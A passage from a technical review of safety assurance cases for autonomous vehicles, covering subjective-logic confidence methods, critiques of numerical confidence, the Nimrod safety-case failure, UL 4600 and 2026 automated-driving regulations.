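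*CUBICS* then combines the situations into one opinion, weighted by how often each occurs. The expected recall is again 65.3%, because the weights come from the same images. But the uncertainty is 0.00174, about 21 times the 0.000081 obtained by pooling all the results. By the formula for u, this corresponds to about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. The extra uncertainty reflects the situations with little data and the imprecise estimate of how often each one occurs. The combined uncertainty is still small, so an engineer who reads only the combined opinion would not learn about the problem in fog.

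The car may also misjudge its situation. If it assigns fog a probability of 80% and clear weather 20%, *CUBICS* counts a missed detection as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear weather. *CUBICS* also tests the effect of wrong labels by moving up to half of the clear-day results into more difficult situations. This made the detector look better in those situations than it was, especially where there was little other data.

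The formula in *CUBICS* implies that uncertainty falls as the wrong evidence accumulates, although the paper reports that uncertainty rises and keeps the estimates from becoming overconfident. Adding 1% of the clear-day results to the 22 observations in fog raises the expected recall from 25% to 51%, which makes the estimate less accurate, yet the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030.

The experiments cover only individual components, so they do not test whether one component's guarantees can support the next one's assumptions. The figures also count people in separate images, not people the car detects in time to brake. Fog may affect several sensors at once. Dividing the results by situation would help reveal this, but only for conditions that somebody has listed.

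### Updating confidence during operation

*CUBICS* gives old and new observations equal weight, so a large set of old results can hide a new problem. If a detector found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones in tests and then misses ten in a row on the road, its expected recall falls only from 95.6% to 95.2%.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use a cone detector with these test results to demonstrate a faster response. They attach a safety performance indicator to a claim in the argument. This is a measurement with a threshold, an idea from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. The update has four steps:

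1. A monitor examines ten camera frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.
2. The monitor turns the ten results into an opinion. Three violations, for example, give a belief of 7/12, a disbelief of 3/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12.
3. The method adds this evidence to the existing opinion about the detector, which reduces the uncertainty.
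4. It then moves some of the belief to disbelief as a penalty. The more violations there are, the more it moves.

In simulated drives, belief in the detector fell promptly after violations and recovered slowly. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues chose a quick response over an exact statistical update. The resulting belief value can serve as an alarm, but because of the penalty for violations, it no longer estimates the detector's success rate and is not comparable with the rate that a contract requires.

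The monitor counts a frame without any cones as a success, so driving on an empty road would raise confidence in the cone detector without testing it. Skipping those frames would fix this flaw. The threshold is also lenient, since a frame in which the detector misses four of nine cones counts as evidence for a claim of about 95% recall.

The right answers are harder to obtain on a real road. The simulator supplies the position of every cone, but a car would need another source, such as a second sensor or people who label the recordings later. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although a lorry that hides a cone in one group may still hide it in the next.

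### Calculating confidence through a whole argument

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend the calculation to a complete GSN diagram. Every goal, assumption and item of evidence gets an opinion, and each kind of connection gets a rule:

| Connection | Rule |
|---|---|
| All the sub-goals must hold | Combine them like a logical AND |
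| Any one sub-goal is enough | Combine them like a logical OR |
| Independent sources support the same claim | Add up the evidence, which lowers the uncertainty |
| A premise supports a conclusion | Use conditional deduction, with one opinion for a true premise and one for a false premise |

The last rule lets an author express doubt about a reasoning step as well as about the evidence. It also applies to assumptions. The author can keep a goal conditional on its assumption, or include the assumption in the goal's opinion once and record this so that nobody applies it again higher in the argument. This resolves part of the ambiguity about context that Rushby criticised in GSN.

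In one example, an argument about two hazards rests on three items of evidence. Each step has a belief of 0.95 if its premise is true and full disbelief if the premise is false. Even if all the evidence is beyond doubt, the top claim gets a belief of only 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14. With more realistic evidence, it gets a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Each extra step reduces belief, so spelling out the reasoning can give the top claim a lower belief than leaving steps out.

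When there is little evidence about what happens if a premise is false, they recommend starting from high disbelief. In the traffic sign example, full disbelief in the resilience claim would reduce the result from 98% to 89%. A company should therefore choose the level of disbelief before anyone sees the result.

The rules for AND, OR and adding up evidence require independent sources, which the paper acknowledges is often unrealistic. If two reports use the same 510 test images, treating the reports as independent halves the uncertainty from 0.004 to 0.002 without any new evidence. Obtaining opinions about the steps is also a practical problem, because an argument with 1,000 steps needs 2,000 opinions, and many would come from expert judgement.

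### Objections to numerical confidence

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve earlier techniques, one of which applied Jøsang's opinions to the whole argument. For nine of them, they changed a published example slightly and got an implausible result. The other three had no example that they could reproduce or adapt. Some of the results were:

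- **Good evidence hides bad evidence.** An argument covers 21 hazards. When the evidence for one of them changes from good to almost worthless, the score for the top claim falls only from 0.801 to 0.765.
- **The score depends on how engineers count hazards.** If they describe 19 of the well-supported hazards in that argument as a single hazard, the score falls from 0.765 to 0.079. The system and the evidence are the same.
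- **Doubt about the hazard list has little effect.** Confidence that the list is complete drops from 99.9% to 0.1%, but confidence in the system's safety drops only from 90.0% to 86.4%.
- **A checklist rewards the wrong thing.** Two incompetent engineers can earn full marks for a hazard log because the records show who they are and which workshops they attended.

The traffic sign example has a more extreme form of the third case's weakness, because its expected value stays the same however doubtful the assumptions are.

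Graydon and Holloway also looked for evidence that the techniques work. One team had tested its method on 31 students, but apparently used the same answers to set the method's parameters and to judge its accuracy. Another had shown its method to 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but their opinion doesn't show that it does.

Graydon and Holloway reply that only experiments or historical studies could establish that a numerical method is useful on average even if it fails in unusual cases, as its defenders can argue. Defenders can also argue that such a method is at least systematic, but Graydon and Holloway reply that a systematic method can be systematically wrong. A precise figure may also persuade people to trust an assessment more than they would trust a verbal one with equally little support.

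They suggest three tests. Different people who assess the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments for the same system should get similar scores. Over time, systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. None of the four papers on subjective logic discussed here reports such a test. The criticism applies least to *CUBICS*, since it mostly counts detections and its simulation compares the estimates with known failure rates. In their traffic sign paper, Herd and colleagues accept that no formalism can guarantee the confidence it calculates, and they want authors to add doubts about the evidence to the argument.

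### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, answer the criticism by calculating confidence only after people have accepted the argument on other grounds. Their method, Assurance 2.0, has three stages:

1. Reviewers check that the sub-claims of each step, if true, establish the claim above them, and that the evidence is good enough to accept them as true. A "sideclaim" states any condition the step depends on, such as a complete list of hazards.
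2. They search for defeaters, which are reasons why the argument may be wrong. They must refute each defeater, correct the problem or show that the remaining risk is negligible.
3. They estimate the confidence in each claim as a probability.

In the traffic sign example, one defeater is that the network missed ten signs, which contradicts the requirement as worded. Another is that the car may not notice a dirty lens. The reviewers would have to resolve both before anyone calculated a percentage, so a favourable prior could not hide the missing evidence.

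Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in all the sub-claims, but no longer recommend this in general. Multiplying twenty independent sub-claims at 95% each would give an overall confidence of only 36%, even in a good argument. They now choose the calculation according to how the sub-claims are related. If each covers a separate part of the problem, they take an average. If several address the same concern in different ways, such as testing and code analysis, the combined confidence can be higher than the confidence in any one of them.

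They then multiply the combined confidence in the sub-claims by the confidence in the sideclaim that the hazard list is complete. If the combined confidence in the sub-claims is 90%, confidence in the top claim is 89.9% when the list is 99.9% certain to be complete, 76.5% when it is 85% certain, and 0.09% when it is 0.1% certain.

Their answer to the example with 21 hazards is that reviewers would already have rejected an argument with one worthless item of evidence. This is reasonable, but it relies on the reviewers. If they wrongly accept the weak sub-claim, the average can still hide it.

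The number of sub-claims can also affect an average. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if engineers split the first into ten, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign would give less confidence than the whole campaign. Their objection holds for divided tests but not for ten separate hazards, each with its own full proof, so engineers would need to weight the hazards by risk.

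Defeaters are limited too, because reviewers can respond only to the ones they think of. If nobody notices that the cut-off valve is missing from the fuel-control argument, no one will raise it as a defeater, and the third-stage calculation will start from a false premise.

Numbers can nevertheless help engineers to decide where more work is worthwhile. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk R, in which P is the probability that the argument is correct:

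R = P × (risk if it is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose, for illustration, that engineers are 99% confident in an argument that a system fails once in a million hours. If the argument is wrong, the system may fail once in a hundred hours. The overall rate is then about one failure in 10,000 hours, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong. Further tests showing that the system fails only once in ten million hours would barely change the result unless they also reduced that chance. Finding and correcting a mistake in the argument could reduce the risk far more. But the result depends heavily on the failure rate if the argument is wrong, and engineers usually have the least evidence for that figure.

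## Evidence from practice and what regulators require

Most of the evidence in the earlier sections comes from engineers who tried their own method on one or two systems. The platooning study, for example, showed that the method is feasible but did not show that its arguments are better than handwritten ones. Finding out whether patterns, contracts and GSN make systems safer or arguments cheaper to produce requires comparing projects or reviewers that use them with others that don't.

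### What the surveys found

Gleirscher and Kugele ranked studies of safety patterns by relevance and asked twelve questions about the ones they selected, such as which risks a pattern reduces, which behaviour it guarantees and how the study deals with security. They list about 90 studies by industry, including 23 on cars and 16 on aircraft. They list only six studies under security threats.

They conclude that little research exists on how patterns improve safety claims, how to divide a system's safety into separate local concerns, or how security affects safety. The lack of work on local concerns matters most for contracts, which rely on local obligations adding up to a safe system.

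*A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns* (Odu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 92 studies published between January 2003 and October 2023, found by searching five databases and following links to related papers. It analyses keywords, places of publication and collaboration between researchers, so its results describe activity in the field, not whether patterns work. It excludes work that was not peer-reviewed, which leaves out the safety cases that companies write and rarely publish.

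They report that patterns have appeared for systems that use machine learning, where the requirements may include cybersecurity and ethics. Since 2019, researchers have also studied how security affects safety. Dantas and Nigam's rules and the BriefCASE tools both let engineers look for such effects. But the demonstrations don't measure how many conflicts the rules and tools find that an ordinary team would have missed.

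### Few experiments with reviewers

There appear to be few controlled studies of whether GSN, patterns or modular cases help reviewers find faults or save effort, and none that settles the question. Holloway noted that no adequate experiment had compared GSN with text. Odu and colleagues report that Patrick Graydon surveyed 20 studies proposing formal assurance arguments and found that most contained speculation about the benefits of formality but did not show that the benefits were real.

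Some projects report effort. ACCORD's developers, for example, estimated the hours of human review. No second team did the same work by hand, so the estimate doesn't show how much time the system saved.

A simple experiment would be useful. Researchers could plant a known fault in an argument, such as the missing cut-off valve in the fuel-control example, give one group of reviewers a GSN version and another a prose version, and count how many in each group find it. If 40% of reviewers find the fault in prose and 60% find it in GSN, the experiment needs about 97 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Planting several faults in each argument would reduce that number, but experienced safety assessors are still scarce and expensive. This tempts researchers to use students, who may read an argument quite differently.

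The experiment should also record the time taken and the number of false alarms. To test the combined method, it would need versions with and without pattern contracts, and at least one with a contract that omits an assumption, because an omitted assumption is what went wrong in the platooning case.

### The Nimrod safety case

Without experiments, failures provide some evidence. The best documented is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British maritime patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

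Escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct in a compartment next to a fuel tank. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design decisions. The original design, from about 1969, put the duct in that compartment. About ten years later, engineers added a cooling unit that drew hot air through the duct during flight. Air-to-air refuelling equipment, first fitted hurriedly for the Falklands War of 1982 and made permanent in 1989, created a new way for fuel to escape.

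The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the safety case between 2001 and 2005 with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team. The defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. The people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports.

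The safety case also rated fuel leaks as improbable. The Royal Air Force's inquiry found that the fleet averaged about 40 leaks a year between 2000 and 2005, so the maintenance records already contained evidence against the rating.

Patterns and contracts could have exposed some of these faults and concealed others:

| Fault | What could have exposed it | What could have made it worse |
|---|---|---|
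| Many hazards remained open or unclassified | GSN's mark for undeveloped goals, with software that rejects a final argument containing any | A program that closes each goal with a reference to "further work" |
| The leak rating contradicted the maintenance records | A contract with a limit on leaks, compared with operational data as Jaradat proposes | A complete branch that cites the wrong rating as its evidence |
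| Later changes brought heat and fuel together | Contracts that limit how long the duct is hot and where fuel can escape | A search for affected contracts that finds nothing because nobody wrote those limits down |
| The authors assumed the aircraft was safe | Defeaters, which oblige somebody to look for reasons why the claim is false | A pattern that begins with "the aircraft is acceptably safe" and asks only for support |
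| The independent adviser did not read the reports | Nothing in GSN or a contract | A polished diagram that makes reading the reports seem unnecessary |

The design changes are the strongest argument for contracts. If the duct's designers had recorded that it would be hot only for short periods, the cooling unit would have violated an explicit assumption. But they would have had to recognise in 1969 that this mattered, and their successors would have had to keep the contract for decades. The Ariane 5 engineers faced the same difficulty over a much shorter time.

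The unresolved hazards are easier to deal with because a program can count them. But BAE Systems already had these hazards in its records, so a count would have helped only if somebody had been willing to delay the safety case.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and closer to the people who operate the equipment. Automatic generation could work against this advice by making long arguments easy to produce. It could also free engineers to inspect the aircraft and talk to its crews, unless managers use the time saved as a reason to employ fewer engineers.

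### UL 4600

Two decades after the Nimrod safety case, car makers have to write similar documents for self-driving vehicles. The most detailed guidance is UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020. It requires a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence for the whole life of an autonomous product, and an independent assessment of it. The standard has long lists of hazards, mistakes and other topics, which car makers must address or explain why they don't apply. It sets no minimum test mileage or pass mark for driving.

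These lists could help prevent omissions such as the missing cut-off valve, but only on topics that somebody has already thought of. UL 4600 also requires the safety performance indicators described in the previous section, which can show after release that a claim in the argument is false. The standard does not prescribe GSN. Suppliers may prepare part of a safety case for a component before they know which vehicle will use it, if they state their assumptions. These assumptions serve much the same purpose as the assumptions in a contract.

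### Binding rules for automated vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with a shared technical basis. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States and China may adopt into national law. Both cover systems at Level 3 and above. Level 3 systems drive themselves in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over.

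| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Is a safety case required? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Yes, and an approval authority reviews it |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted, but without legal effect until a country implements it | Yes |
| China's mandatory standard | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 | The announcement does not mention one |
| Britain's draft Statement of Safety Principles | Consultation closed on 9 September | No, but British type approval is due to follow the UN rules |

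According to the United Nations treaty notice (2026), the draft UN Regulation arrived on 28 July and governments have six months to block it. It therefore cannot take effect before late January 2027. The EU already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks (EUR-Lex).

A manufacturer has to show that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and on-road monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. A poor safety case could therefore do more damage under these rules than under rules with fixed tests.

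China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced its standard on 4 August 2026. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that it applies to Level 3 systems and to Level 4 systems, which need no driver to take over within their operating domain. Manufacturers must improve safety assurance throughout a product's life and carry out simulations, field tests and road tests. The standard may also require a safety case, since the ministry said in June that it would build on the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Sina Auto's *Automated Driving Safety Enters the Safety Case Era* (2026) reports the view of Li Jun, a professor at Tsinghua University, who said in June, before the standard's release, that UN, American and Chinese rules were converging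 on safety cases.

Britain's draft contains ten principles about vehicle behaviour, such as responding to hazards early and adapting to the weather. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the minister will use them to decide whether a vehicle can drive safely and legally by itself. The safety case is part of type approval under the UN rules, which is a separate process. The department intends to cover cyber resilience outside the draft, so engineers will have to connect it to safety themselves. One principle resembles a contract with a runtime monitor, in that a vehicle should drive itself only within its design limits and have a strategy for when it may exceed them.

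The department rejected a numerical safety target, partly because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology association ITS UK, supports the principles but asks for objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) expects the full British system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

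### What the rules leave open

None of these rules appears to require GSN, design patterns or component contracts. The UN texts require claims, arguments and evidence, which an engineer can present in GSN or in prose. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers in the United States, objected in detail to the structure prescribed in the January draft, but not to any compulsory notation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that draft guidance on the rules covers the structure of safety cases, so the final guidance could still recommend a notation.

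The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports safety cases in principle. Its main legal objection is that American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against objective performance standards, whereas under the draft an authority would review a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale. It also complains that the draft mixes the argument that a vehicle is safe with the argument that it complies with the regulation. This concern is reasonable after Nimrod, where people produced the required document instead of finding the hazards.

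The lobby group also argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft expects. Standard argument patterns might ease this shortage, because assessors would know where to look for each claim. They might also encourage assessors to check only that every part of the pattern is filled in, and not whether the argument is sound. The draft calls for an independent review but, according to the group, doesn't specify the reviewers' qualifications or whether they must come from outside the company. Requiring outside reviewers would not be enough by itself, since QinetiQ was a separate company and its review still failed.

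Car makers also want to prevent courts from using internal safety analyses as admissions of fault. Without such protection, a company has a reason to leave doubts out of its safety case, including the undeveloped goals and defeaters that a reviewer most needs to see. But the protection might also make it harder for injured people to prove that the company knew about a danger.
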